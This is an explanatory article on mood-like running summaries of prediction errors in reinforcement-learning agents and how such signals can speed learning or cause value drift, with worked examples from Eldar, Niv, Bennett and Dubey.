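# Mood-like global signals in learned value functions and their risks for goal stability

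## What would count as a mood in a learning agent

In everyday psychology, mood is a background state that outlasts the events that caused it and affects how a person experiences later ones. Some neuroscientists describe it more mechanically, as a single running summary of whether things have lately gone better or worse than expected, which raises or lowers how good the next reward seems. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) set out a leading version of this theory in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* and argued that the mechanism helps animals learn faster where many rewards rise and fall together. Their theory uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical scores. The same mechanism could therefore run inside an artificial agent, whether or not anyone intended it, and might change what that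 agent comes to value.

### Reward, value and surprise

An agent, in reinforcement learning, is a program that observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a step that pays nothing now may lead somewhere good. So the agent learns a value function: an estimate of how much future reward follows from each state (a situation it can be in) or from each action. It learns by comparing what it expected with what it got. The reward received minus the reward expected is the reward prediction error, positive when things go better than expected. The agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of that error, and this fraction is the step size:

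new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

Take an option that always pays 10, an agent that starts with an estimate of 0, and a step size of 0.1.

| Update | Estimate before | Reward | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 10 | 8.1 | 2.71 |

The reward never changes, but the error shrinks with each update because the estimate moves closer to the reward. After n updates the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 9 at the twenty-second update. A step size of 1 would replace the estimate with the latest reward, which works badly when rewards are noisy. A very small step size averages out the noise but makes the estimate lag behind real changes.

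When there are several states, the agent also has to account for the state an action leads to. The prediction error becomes the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. An outcome can therefore be better than the agent expected even when it brings no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an unrewarded move from a state valued at 5 to one valued at 10 produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4.

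The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. If a state is worth 6 on average and one action there is worth 8, that action has an advantage of 2. When the state values are accurate, the prediction error after an action equals, on average, the action's advantage, so a running summary can use either.

### Three properties of a mood

Mood, as the word is used from here on, means a single slowly changing quantity that sums up recent prediction errors (or advantages) and is not tied to any one state or action. The simplest formula has the same shape as the one for values, with a step size of its own:

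new mood = old mood + mood step size × (prediction error − old mood)

The first property is that mood integrates errors over time. With a mood step size of 0.1, this formula and the errors from the table take mood from 0 to 1, then 1.8, then 2.43. Older errors still count, but their weight decays. Psychologists fit similar formulas to people's moods. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) had 163 healthy volunteers rate their mood during games and quizzes, and found that models with this kind of decay described the ratings accurately.

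Second, a mood is not about anything in particular. A surprise has a specific cause, but the mood it produces carries over into later situations. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, treat this carryover as a necessary condition for calling a state a mood. Their example is an animal that has met repeated threats and stays anxious when no threat is present. In people, the carryover extends to decisions unrelated to what caused the mood. Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023), in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, used feedback on quiz answers to raise or lower the mood of 102 participants, who then chose between a small reward with no drawbacks and a larger one that involved risk, delay or effort. Participants chose the larger reward about 5 percentage points more often during periods of good mood.

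Philosophers disagree about whether moods lack an object. Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, lists several authors who say that a mood does have an object, but a very general one, such as the whole world or things in general. Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, answer that such accounts miss the diffuseness that separates moods from emotions, and they revive the older view that a mood is a disposition to react in certain ways. The dispute matters little for a learning agent, because a value function has no entry for "everything", so a mood about everything is as detached from particular states and actions as a mood about nothing.

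The third property is that mood depends on context. A reward of 10 lifts the mood of an agent that expected 5 and lowers the mood of an agent that expected 15. Expectations come from experience, so the same reward can lift an agent's mood at one time and lower it later. Eldar and colleagues draw on laboratory work in which people's happiness tracked whether things were going better than expected rather than their total earnings.

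This is one of several possible definitions. Nettle and Bateson place moods on two axes, readiness to respond to reward and readiness to respond to punishment, so a creature can be depressed without being anxious. A single number cannot represent that. Clark, Watson and Friston (2018), in *What is mood?*, propose that emotions are short-term fluctuations in how confident the brain is about the consequences of action, and that mood is the long-run level it expects that confidence to have. The advantage of a single running summary is that one can define it in a line and work out how it affects learned values.

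Here, "mood-like signal" means any running summary of errors in an artificial agent, with no claim that the agent experiences anything. Such a summary is computed the same way whether or not a feeling accompanies it. Nettle and Bateson likewise built their framework to apply to any organism, including those that cannot report feelings and may have none. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* reserves "feelings" for conscious experience and allows that emotions may be subconscious. Cassaghi goes further and denies that moods have any felt character of their own, even in people, but the definition used here does not depend on that claim.

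### Four things that mood is not

An emotion, in these models, is the response to one event. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, describes a review of more than 100 academic definitions, combined with written answers from 106 people. Together they indicated that emotions are short and have an identifiable cause, while moods last longer and have a vaguer one. In a simulation study, *Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders on social performance*, an agent's emotion equals a single prediction error, and its mood moves towards each emotion by a set fraction. Apart from the effect of a squashing function that keeps mood between −1 and 1, a fraction of 1 makes mood identical to the latest emotion, and a fraction of 0 keeps mood constant. The difference between mood and emotion is therefore a matter of degree, and a signal with a fraction close to 1 hardly counts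 as a mood.

Reward is easier to separate from mood. Suppose the agent keeps choosing the option that always gives a reward of 10, and mood does not yet influence how it perceives rewards. Mood climbs to about 3.9 around the tenth update, then falls to roughly 0.3 by the fiftieth. The agent still receives 10 every time, but mood was responding to an improvement that is now over.

A learning rate (also called the step size) can be hard to distinguish from a mood, because an agent in a low mood and an agent that learns slowly both respond weakly to good outcomes. Mood and learning rate have different effects when an agent expects a reward of 5 and receives 5. The error is zero, so the agent's estimate stays the same at any learning rate. But if a good mood makes the reward look like 6, the error is 1, and the agent raises an estimate that was already correct. The strength of this effect is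 the mood bias. An agent with no mood bias could keep a perfect tally of its surprises, but the tally would not affect its learning. Eldar and colleagues report that in people, reduced valuation of reward explains the weak effect of rewards in depressed mood better than slower learning does.

When Eldar and colleagues say that mood represents momentum, they mean environmental momentum, the rate at which rewards in the surroundings are rising or falling. If every payment is 0.1 higher than the last and the step size is 0.1, the agent's estimate trails behind by a constant amount, and both the prediction error and mood settle at 1. Optimiser momentum is different. It is a technique for training neural networks that adds part of the previous update to the current one. Like mood, it carries the past forward, and for a single estimate in a table it amounts to a fading sum of that estimate's errors.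 But it keeps a separate record for each network parameter, and it changes how the parameters are updated without changing the reward the agent perceives. Parameters often serve many states at once, so some spillover between states can occur, but optimiser momentum still isn't one shared quantity.

### Two hard cases: a running average and a thermostat

Many learning programs already contain a global number that resembles a mood. They keep a running average of all rewards and subtract it from each new one. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain why this helps, using the example of a loop of three states. The only reward is 3, received on the step from the first state to the second, so the average is 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is a constant of 100 that the three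 states share and that doesn't affect the choice between them. Subtracting the average reward first changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which keeps the differences between states but spares the agent from learning the shared 100 for each one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applies the method to deep-learning agents on simulated robots and Atari games.

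This average integrates over time and belongs to no particular state. What it lacks is the third property, because it follows rewards and ignores expectations. Faced with the option that always pays 10, it rises to 10 and stays there, while mood returns to zero. It also pushes in the opposite direction: a high average makes the next reward look smaller, whereas a good mood makes it look larger. And once the average has settled, it takes the same amount off every reward. Naik and colleagues show that an average that is wrong by some amount shifts all the values equally, which leaves their ranking alone. (While the average is still moving this is less clean, since options that the agent tries at different times suffer different deductions.)

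The second version is harder to classify. It updates the average with the prediction error instead of the reward, which produces a shared number driven by surprise and almost exactly matches the definition of mood. But the number still settles near the average reward, and the program still subtracts it, so it seems better to call it a baseline.

Carrillo and colleagues contrast models in which prediction errors drive mood with their own model, in which the net value of actions (reward minus cost) drives it. Mood in their model represents how much reward is generally available, rather than whether that amount is increasing. Under that theory, a running average of reward is a fair candidate for a mood, and a baseline differs from it only in being subtracted.

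A thermostat resembles a mood only loosely. It compares the temperature with a set point and acts on the difference. Lane describes the regulation of human feelings similarly, as a loop that monitors a state against a reference value and corrects the difference. The simplest thermostat doesn't qualify as a mood because it has no memory. Some controllers add up past errors and so integrate over time, but the sum reflects only the temperature of one room. The reference also stays fixed until someone changes it. After a month at 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 registers the same shortfall as on the first day, whereas an agent with a learned expectation would have got used to the lower temperature.

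### Reward, value and goal

For questions about stability, it is better to distinguish reward, value and goal, although reinforcement learning usually treats the reward signal as the definition of the agent's goal. If designers train a delivery robot on customer ratings, the rating is the reward, and the robot's estimate that the route over the bridge leads to good ratings is a value. The robot's goal is whatever it reliably steers towards, including in situations that training never covered, and the ratings alone do not determine what that is. A robot that aims to deliver parcels and one that aims for high ratings would behave the same way until a customer offered five stars for an undelivered parcel. The learned values and the goal remain after training ends, even if the ratings stop.

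Goal stability means that an agent keeps pursuing the same thing over time, though its beliefs about how to get it may change for good reason. If the bridge closes and the robot switches to the tunnel, a value has changed for a good reason, but the goal is the same. Suppose instead that a run of lucky ratings puts the robot in a good mood while it is working near the harbour, and it learns to overrate harbour streets. Its values are now wrong, but its goal may or may not have changed. It may still be trying to deliver parcels and be doing it worse, or it may have begun to seek out the harbour for its own sake.

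Any agent that combines learned values with a mood-like signal raises three questions. The first is whether mood and expectation reinforce each other and move the agent's values away from the true rewards, even though those rewards have not changed (drift). The second is whether surprises about one thing change the value of something unrelated (overgeneralisation). The third is whether an outsider who can arrange what the agent experiences could profit from its mood or use it to steer the agent (exploitability).

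## What a mood could be good for

A designer could avoid all three problems by leaving mood out, but theorists argue that mood can help an agent adapt faster when its surroundings change. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state has to relearn each one after a change, and a shared record of recent surprises can shorten that work. A designer might therefore add such a record on purpose. An agent with memory, trained in many changing environments, might also develop one without being designed to, because keeping it would earn more reward. The case for mood is mostly theoretical and consists of derivations and simulations.

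### Five fruit trees after rain

Eldar and colleagues explain the benefit with the example of an animal that forages among fruit trees. Rain or sunshine can make fruit more abundant on every tree at once, but an animal that learns about each tree separately discovers the change one tree at a time. If the animal has moods, several pleasant surprises in a row cheer it up. The next fruit then seems better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

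Their rule for learning about a tree is the ordinary one with a bonus for mood:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + w × mood − old estimate)

Mood follows the same formula as before, averaging the errors without the bonus. The weight w sets the strength of the mood bias, and a weight of 0 removes it.

Suppose each of five trees used to yield 10, and the animal expects 10 from each. After the rain every tree yields 20. The animal visits them in turn, with both step sizes at 0.2 and w at 1. At the first tree its mood is still 0, so that tree's estimate rises from 10 to 12, as it would without mood. The surprise lifts mood to 2, which makes the second tree's yield look like 22 and raises that tree's estimate to 12.4. By the fifth tree mood has reached 5.9, and that tree's estimate rises from 10 to 13.2.

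| Round of visits | Average estimate without mood | Average estimate with mood | Mood at end of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 20.0 | 0.8 |

With mood, the average estimate reaches 19 in four rounds. Without it, this takes eleven. Mood also fades as the estimates catch up, which fits the view of Eldar and colleagues that a mood is most useful if it lasts only until expectations have adjusted. (In the seventh round the average overshoots slightly, to 20.1, a mild case of the instability that stronger mood biases can cause.)

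A larger step size would speed up learning too. At 0.44, an animal without a mood would also reach 19 in four rounds. But harvests vary by chance, and a larger step size makes the estimates noisier. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.44 raises the variance of a settled estimate from about 11% to about 28% of the variance of a single harvest. The animal with a mood learns as fast with roughly half that noise, because its mood averages surprises from several trees and the chance variation partly cancels out.

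### A shared factor and a trend

Behind the example are statistical models of how an environment produces rewards. Eldar and colleagues write down each model and work out which learning rule makes the best use of past rewards. In the plainest model, every tree's average yield wanders independently:

vₛ(t) = vₛ(t−1) + εₛ(t)

Here vₛ(t) is the average yield of tree s at time t, and εₛ(t) is a random change that affects only that tree. Each harvest varies around this average. In this world, the best available rule is the ordinary one, which keeps a separate estimate for each tree.

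The shared-factor model adds a term:

vₛ(t) = vₛ(t−1) + g(t) + εₛ(t)

The factor g(t), which might be the effect of the weather, is a random number with an average of zero, drawn again at each step and shared by all the trees it affects. A surprise at one tree is now evidence about the others, and the evidence is stronger when the shared factor varies more. Suppose the variances are 4 for the shared factor, 1 for the tree's own change and 5 for harvest luck. If the animal knew all the yields exactly before the change and now finds 10 more fruit than it expected, its best guess is that 4 came from the shared factor, 1 from this tree alone and 5 from luck. It should raise its estimate by 5 for this tree and by 4 for each of the others, even before visiting them.

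That calculation is easy with one known factor. It gets much harder when there are an unknown number of factors, each affecting only some of the trees, such as those in one valley. Using mood instead requires only one extra number, and amounts to assuming that places the animal visits close together have changed in similar ways. Mood is cruder than the full calculation because it changes how the animal perceives the next reward but not its stored estimates. An animal that returns to a distant valley in a good mood still arrives with its old expectations, and only then begins to revise them.

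In the trend model, a change in yield tends to continue:

v(t) = v(t−1) + m(t) + ε(t), with m(t) = m(t−1) + a small random change

Unlike the weather factor g, which varies independently from day to day, m persists, so yesterday's value is a good guide to today's. The best estimate of m is again a running average of recent prediction errors, and in this sense mood represents environmental momentum. A mood can therefore help even an animal with a single tree. If the tree's yield rises by 1 between visits, the estimate of an ordinary learner with a step size of 0.2 trails the yield by 5. Adding mood with a weight of 1 cuts the gap to 2.5. Mood cannot close the gap completely, because it comes from the errors and would disappear with them. When winter approaches, the same mechanism lowers expectations faster, so the animal can change its behaviour sooner, for example by hibernating.

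Eldar and colleagues suspect that rewards are usually linked for animals and people, since success in gaining skills, resources, status and mates tends to go together. That is plausible, but their argument shows only that a mood would help in environments where rewards are linked. It doesn't show how common those environments are, which could differ for an artificial agent.

### The evolutionary argument

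Nettle and Bateson reach a similar conclusion without a formula for learning. They argue that mood adjusts an animal's thresholds for responding to possible threats and opportunities based on its recent experience. Suppose that fleeing always works and uses 1 unit of energy, while staying when a predator is near does harm equal to losing 100 units. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 100. If a rustle in the grass means a predator 1 time in 200 in a quiet area and 1 time in 30 in an area with recent attacks, the animal should ignore the rustle in the quiet area but flee from the same sound in the other. An anxious mood preserves information about the attacks after they end. This helps only if the recent past predicts the near future, which the trend model also assumes.

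The two accounts have different implications for stability. A mood that shifts a threshold can leave no lasting effect, since the animal reacts to rustles as it did before once it calms down. In Eldar and colleagues' account, mood changes how rewarding an outcome seems, which alters the value estimates the animal stores. An artificial agent could have the first kind of mood without any risk of distorting its learned values, although its behaviour would still vary with its mood.

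Eldar and colleagues also argue that moods are so common, and have such large effects, that they must have given our ancestors a significant advantage. This argument is weaker than the mathematical one, because a common trait can be a side effect of another useful one, and an advantage for animals with limited memory may not carry over to a machine that can store the full history of each source of reward.

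### A substitute for optimiser momentum

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, connect mood to optimiser momentum. Their agent is an actor-critic, a learner with two parts. The critic estimates how good each state is. The actor holds the policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the ordinary learner changes the policy like this:

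change in policy = step size × advantage × direction

The direction is the change to the actor's parameters that makes the latest action more likely. The update follows this direction when the advantage is positive and reverses it when the advantage is negative, so the agent comes to prefer actions that turn out better than its average for that state.

Single outcomes are noisy, and the policy can zigzag on its way to a good solution. Optimiser momentum smooths the path, but at the cost of a separate memory for every parameter. Bennett and colleagues propose that mood does roughly the same job with a single number, a leaky sum of advantages:

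new mood = λ × old mood + advantage

The leak λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old advantages fade. In its simplest form, the shortcut replaces the advantage in the policy update with the new mood:

change in policy = step size × (advantage + λ × old mood) × direction

True momentum multiplies each past advantage by its own direction, while the shortcut multiplies all of them by the current direction. If the agent has been repeating the same action in the same state, the directions are nearly identical, so the two methods give similar updates. With λ at 0.5, three actions in a row with an advantage of 2 produce moods of 2, 3 and 3.5, so the third update is 75% larger than it would be without mood.

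The approximation fails when the actions differ. If the fourth action is a new one with an advantage of −1, mood is still positive, at 0.5 × 3.5 − 1 = 0.75, so the agent makes that action more likely even though it was worse than average. True momentum would have kept strengthening the earlier action and weakened this one. Bennett and colleagues conclude from simulations in three environments that the approximation can still speed up the learning of good actions where the environment is complex or the rewards are noisy.

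More recent work on artificial agents supports the part of this argument about momentum. Chelu and Precup (2025), in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*, add momentum to the policy updates of actor-critic agents that use neural networks. They show mathematically that it reduces the number of steps needed to reach the best policy, provided that errors in the agent's value estimates stay below a certain size. In their numerical experiments, momentum helped most where few routes connect the states and rewards lie far in the future. Because they model mood as this momentum, their results are better evidence that optimiser momentum is useful than that a single shared number can replace it.

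### Why the road not taken affects mood

The two theories make different predictions about counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Consider an agent that is equally likely to pick either of two closed boxes and expects 5 from each. It opens one and finds 5, so the prediction error is zero and, on a prediction-error account, its mood should not be affected. Then it learns that the other box held 15. The error is still zero because nothing about the chosen box has changed.

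The advantage does change, because it compares the chosen action with the state as a whole. Given what the agent now knows, the boxes were worth 5 and 15, so a 50/50 choice between them was worth 10. The agent chose the box worth 5, which gave its choice an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5, and its mood fell. If the other box had been worth −5, the 50/50 choice would have been worth 0, the advantage would have been +5, and the agent's mood would have risen. This matches the familiar experience of regret and relief. A prediction-error theory can explain the effect by adding a second error for the forgone option, but Bennett and colleagues get it from the definition of advantage alone.

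They give the same explanation for why people tend to feel worse about a bad outcome when it followed an unusual choice. Suppose an action led to 0 and the alternative would have led to 10. If the agent takes this action nine times in ten, the state's value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the action's advantage is 0 − 1 = −1. If it takes the action only one time in ten, the state's value is 9, and the advantage is −9.

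Information alone could therefore change an artificial agent's mood. Someone who controls what the agent is told about the options it passed up could change the signal without altering any reward it receives.

### Learning from a distorted reward

In both theories, an agent learns from something other than the reward it actually got. It might seem that this could only hurt. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested the general idea with simulated agents. The designer wants an agent to collect as much true reward as possible during a limited lifetime but is free to let it learn from a different number:

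learned-from reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

The expectation is the agent's current estimate for the action it took. The aspiration is a level the designer sets, the same for every state. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that produced the most true reward, and also tuned the step size and the amount of random exploration. The agents moved around a grid with walls, poison, traps that were hard to leave, and one square of food worth 1 point per step. In some versions, the agent landed on a random square after each meal and had to find its way back to the food.

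| Environment (7 × 7 grid) | True reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The gains are large and come from two mechanisms. The first is visible in a smaller test with four squares in a row and food on the last one. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square counts as −0.95, so its value drops below zero. Untried squares keep their starting value of zero, so the agent moves on to them and soon finds the food. An agent that learns from true reward sees zero everywhere, so it wanders at random.

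The second mechanism helps when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives 1 point on every step comes to value the food square at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. Subtracting the aspiration leaves 0.05 points per step and a value of 5, and subtracting the expectation as well lowers the value to 1.04. When the food disappears, the agent takes a long time to unlearn an estimate of 100, and until then it stays on the empty square. Agents with the lower estimates leave quickly.

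The simulations show that an agent can earn more true reward by learning from a distorted version of it, but they do not test mood. The expectation applies to one action at a time, and the aspiration, though shared by all states, does not respond to surprises. Both are subtracted from the reward, as a baseline is. The comparison also somewhat favored the distorted reward, because the agents that learned from true reward explored only through random moves. Dubey and colleagues checked one common alternative, giving untried actions a high starting value, and report that it does not account for the effect of aspiration.

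They also report drawbacks. On a larger 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to find, agents with a fixed aspiration became too pessimistic. In a simplified version of that grid, eating always returned the agent to the start. Each return further lowered the value of the starting squares, until the agent began to avoid the food that led there. From the square immediately to the left of the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one. In the four-square test, where an aspiration of 0.2 was best, an agent with 0.6 had the right policy at step 20, a wrong one by step 60 and the right one again at step 100, even though the food was worth the same throughout.

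It makes sense that this failure is temporary, because a fixed aspiration, like a settled running average, should not change the final ranking of options. Until the values settle, though, the aspiration has been subtracted many times from squares the agent visits often and only a few times from others. Two remedies worked: subtracting the agent's expectation as well, and lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life, which raised the average true reward in the simplified grid from 132 to 145. Setting the aspiration too low causes a different failure. At −0.1, an empty square counts as rewarding, and the agent will probably never find the food. Agents with aspirations also did poorly when their options were very similar, staying dissatisfied without doing any better.

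### When the benefit disappears

A mood helps with the fruit trees because their yields change together. If the variance of the shared factor is zero, a surprise at one tree gives no information about the rest, so none of it should transfer. Suppose only the first of the five trees improves, from 10 to 20. The surprise still lifts mood, which raises the estimates for the other four trees to between 10.2 and 10.4, although they were already correct. The best weight on mood depends on how much of the variation is shared, so a weight that suits one environment can be too high for another. An agent that can observe the common cause has less use for a mood, even when the trees change together. If it knows that it has rained, it can revise all five estimates at once.

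With a single tree, whether mood helps depends on the trend in yields. If the average yield stays at 10, the only surprises left after learning are due to luck, and their running average doesn't help predict the next harvest. Eldar and colleagues accept that mood can reflect momentum that isn't there and make an animal too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, after three lucky harvests of 14 in a row and an ordinary one of 10, a learner with the same step sizes as before expects 11.6 without mood and 12.2 with it. Mood can also mislead the learner when trends are short. With a mood step size of 0.2, mood takes four steps to move more than halfway to a new level, so if yields rise for three visits and then fall for three, it is still pushing expectations up when the decline begins.

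## Drift: how mood and learned values can feed on each other

In the fruit-tree example, the animal's estimates overshot the true harvest by only about 0.1. With a stronger mood bias, the estimates may never settle. A good mood makes a reward seem larger than it is, so the reward comes as a more pleasant surprise, which improves the mood further. In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, Eldar and Niv (2015) worked out when this loop stops an agent from learning the value of a constant reward. They built their model to explain people's behavior in a slot-machine experiment, but their results on drift come from algebra and simulation, as does nearly all later work on drift.

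### The model, one equation at a time

The agent receives a reward r and has an estimate v of the reward it will get. Its mood m lies between −1 and 1, and f is the mood bias.

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

error = perceived reward − v

new h = h + ηₕ × (error − h)

m = tanh h

new v = v + ηᵥ × error

In the first equation, a neutral mood (m = 0) leaves the reward unchanged, because any number to the power 0 is 1. With f = 1.2, the best possible mood multiplies the reward by 1.2 and the worst divides it by 1.2. With f = 1, mood has no effect. An f below 1 reverses the bias, so a good mood makes rewards look smaller.

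The agent calculates the error from the perceived reward and keeps a running average of it, h, with step size ηₕ. The function tanh then squeezes h into the range from −1 to 1, hardly changing small values but bringing anything above about 2 close to 1. Finally, the agent corrects its estimate with the value step size ηᵥ. The same biased error therefore changes both the mood and the estimate.

Take r = 10, f = 1.2, both step sizes at 0.1, and an agent that starts with no expectation and a neutral mood.

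| Update | Perceived reward | Error | h after | Mood after | v after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 11.49 | 10.49 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 11.91 | 9.86 | 2.74 | 0.99 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 11.98 | 8.95 | 3.36 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

The second error is larger than the first, although the reward is the same and the agent now expects more. Without mood bias, the second error would have been 9.

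At the eighteenth update the estimate passes 10, the true reward, and learning should stop. But mood is still close to its maximum and the reward still looks like 12, so the agent keeps raising its estimate, which peaks at about 11.6 around the thirty-fifth update. By then the errors are small and mood is fading, which makes the reward look smaller, so it falls short of the inflated estimate. These disappointments push mood below zero at the forty-sixth update, and the reward now looks worse than it is. The estimate drops past 10 again and reaches about 9.2 before rising again. Eldar and colleagues likewise say that the escalation ends only when expectations catch up with the reward as the agent perceives it.

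### When the swings persist

Whether such swings die out depends on how the system behaves near its only resting point. For h to stop changing, the error must equal h, and for v to stop changing, the error must be zero. So at the resting point h is zero, mood is neutral, the perceived reward is the real one, and v equals r. Since there is no other resting point, the agent can't settle on a wrong estimate.

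Now suppose the agent is slightly off. Write x for v − r, the amount by which the estimate is wrong. When h is small, tanh h is roughly h, and fʰ is roughly 1 + h × ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm. The perceived reward is then about r + (r ln f) × h, and the two updates become

change in h = ηₕ × [(r ln f − 1) × h − x]

change in x = ηᵥ × [(r ln f) × h − x]

The four coefficients in these lines form the Jacobian matrix, and its eigenvalues determine what happens to a small disturbance. If their real part is negative, the disturbance shrinks. If it is positive, the disturbance grows. An imaginary part means that it swings back and forth on the way. Here the eigenvalues are

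λ = ½ × [T ± √(T² − 4ηᵥηₕ)], with T = ηₕ × (r ln f − 1) − ηᵥ

so everything turns on the sign of T. It is positive when

r ln f > 1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ, or equivalently f > exp((1/r) × (1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ))

Eldar and Niv derive this threshold. In the first version, the left side, r ln f, is the extra reward that the agent perceives per unit of mood. The two terms on the right stabilize the agent. The 1 comes from mood's tendency to fade, and the ratio ηᵥ/ηₕ is how fast expectations catch up relative to how fast mood changes.

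With equal step sizes the threshold depends only on the reward:

| Reward r | Threshold for f | Perceived reward at that f, worst to best mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.14 to 7.39 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 8.19 to 12.21 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 98.0 to 102.0 |

An agent with f = 1.2 is thus stable if its reward is 1 and unstable if its reward is 100, so switching from dollars to cents would be enough to destabilize it. This is a little surprising, because Eldar and Niv let mood multiply the reward so that the bias would work the same way at every scale. The scale still matters because tanh turns an average error of 2 into a nearly maximal mood, whether the usual reward is 1 or 100. With large rewards, a surprise of a few per cent is therefore enough to saturate the mood. If the agent divided each error by the usual reward before averaging it into h, the threshold would be 7.39 at every scale.

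However, a low threshold is not always dangerous. With r = 100 and f just above 1.02, the swings persist but never move the estimate more than about 2% from the true value. The danger arises when rewards are large and the mood bias is well above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the step sizes. With r = 10, it rises to 3.0 when the value step size is 0.1 and the mood step size is 0.01, and falls to 1.12 when the two are swapped. Eldar and colleagues name slow value learning, fast-changing mood and a strong bias as the conditions for instability. Moods are supposed to change slowly, so a mood-like signal that changes much more slowly than the values around it are learned should be fairly safe in this model.

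### The published simulation sits just below the threshold

Eldar and Niv illustrate the instability with the settings used above, r = 10, f = 1.2 and step sizes of 0.1. They say the estimate and the mood oscillate without converging, and they report oscillation for f of 1.2 or more. But the threshold from their formula is 1.22, so at f = 1.2 the linear analysis predicts swings that slowly die away.

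The formula treats learning as continuous, and an agent that learns in separate steps is slightly less stable. Its condition is f > exp((1/r) × (1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ − ηᵥ)), which gives a threshold of 1.21, still above 1.2. Near the resting point, each full swing should therefore be about 22% smaller than the one before. The swings also shrink when the model is calculated forward. After the peak of 11.6 and the trough of 9.2, the next peak is only about 10.7. These first swings shrink faster than 22% because a saturated mood adds less to the reward than the linear approximation assumes. The published number may be rounded. The mismatch makes f = 1.2 a poor example of lasting drift, but it does not affect the threshold itself, which Eldar and Niv confirmed with simulations at other settings.

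A clearer one is f = 1.5. With everything else unchanged, the estimate ends up swinging between a little over 7 and a little over 14, completing a cycle about every 70 updates for as long as the reward keeps coming.

The length of a cycle near the threshold follows from the same eigenvalues. At the threshold T is zero, which leaves λ = ±i√(ηᵥηₕ), a pure oscillation with a period of

2π / √(ηᵥ × ηₕ)

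With both step sizes at 0.1, a cycle takes 2π/0.1, or about 63 updates. Neither the reward nor the mood bias appears in the formula. With both step sizes at 0.01, a cycle takes about 630 updates, so someone running a test of a few hundred updates could easily see only the rising part of the cycle and mistake it for ordinary learning.

### Bounded swings, set off by surprise

In this model, positive feedback between mood and learned values cannot push the estimate up or down without limit. Mood stays between −1 and 1, so the perceived reward always lies between r/f and r × f. Each update moves the estimate part of the way towards the perceived reward, so once the estimate is inside that range, it stays there. If r = 10 and f = 1.5, the range is 6.7 to 15. Eldar and Niv prove a similar but looser bound, that v cannot exceed r × f in size.

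The estimate swings around a point slightly above the true value, because multiplying by mood can raise a reward more than it can lower it. With f = 1.5 and a reward of 10, the best mood adds 5 and the worst subtracts only 3.3, so the estimate averages about 10.6 over a full cycle.

An average close to the truth is little comfort to an agent that has to choose at a particular moment. Suppose it also knows of another option that is always worth 9. In the f = 1.5 example, its estimate of the better option lies below 9 for about two updates in every five, and during that time it ranks the two options wrongly. (If it then acted on this ranking and switched, the course of its mood would change as well, so the fraction holds only while it keeps sampling the better option.)

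Surprise starts the swings. An agent that begins with v = 10 and a neutral mood experiences no error and stays where it is, however large f is. Eldar and Niv confirmed this in simulation and conclude that instability requires an unexpected change in outcomes. Above the threshold, that change can be tiny. With f = 1.3, a small disturbance doubles about every 20 updates until the limits on mood stop it. Fully predictable rewards are rare outside simulations, so the need for a surprise offers little protection.

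Several checks suggest that the result does not depend on details of the model. Eldar and Niv found similar dynamics with:

- step sizes and biases estimated from their human participants
- different starting values
- several states and random outcomes
- a mood without the limits of −1 and 1
- a mood that adds to the reward instead of multiplying it

They also point out that the bias need not come from mood. If surprises directly changed how the agent perceived later rewards, the same loop would arise, and mood could be a side effect. An engineer could therefore build this instability into a program that has nothing people would call a mood.

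### One term makes most of the difference

Which error goes into the mood matters a great deal. In the model above, mood averages errors in the perceived reward, so a good mood helps to sustain itself. The fruit-tree rule left this link out, because mood averaged the errors without the bonus, and the bonus affected only the estimate.

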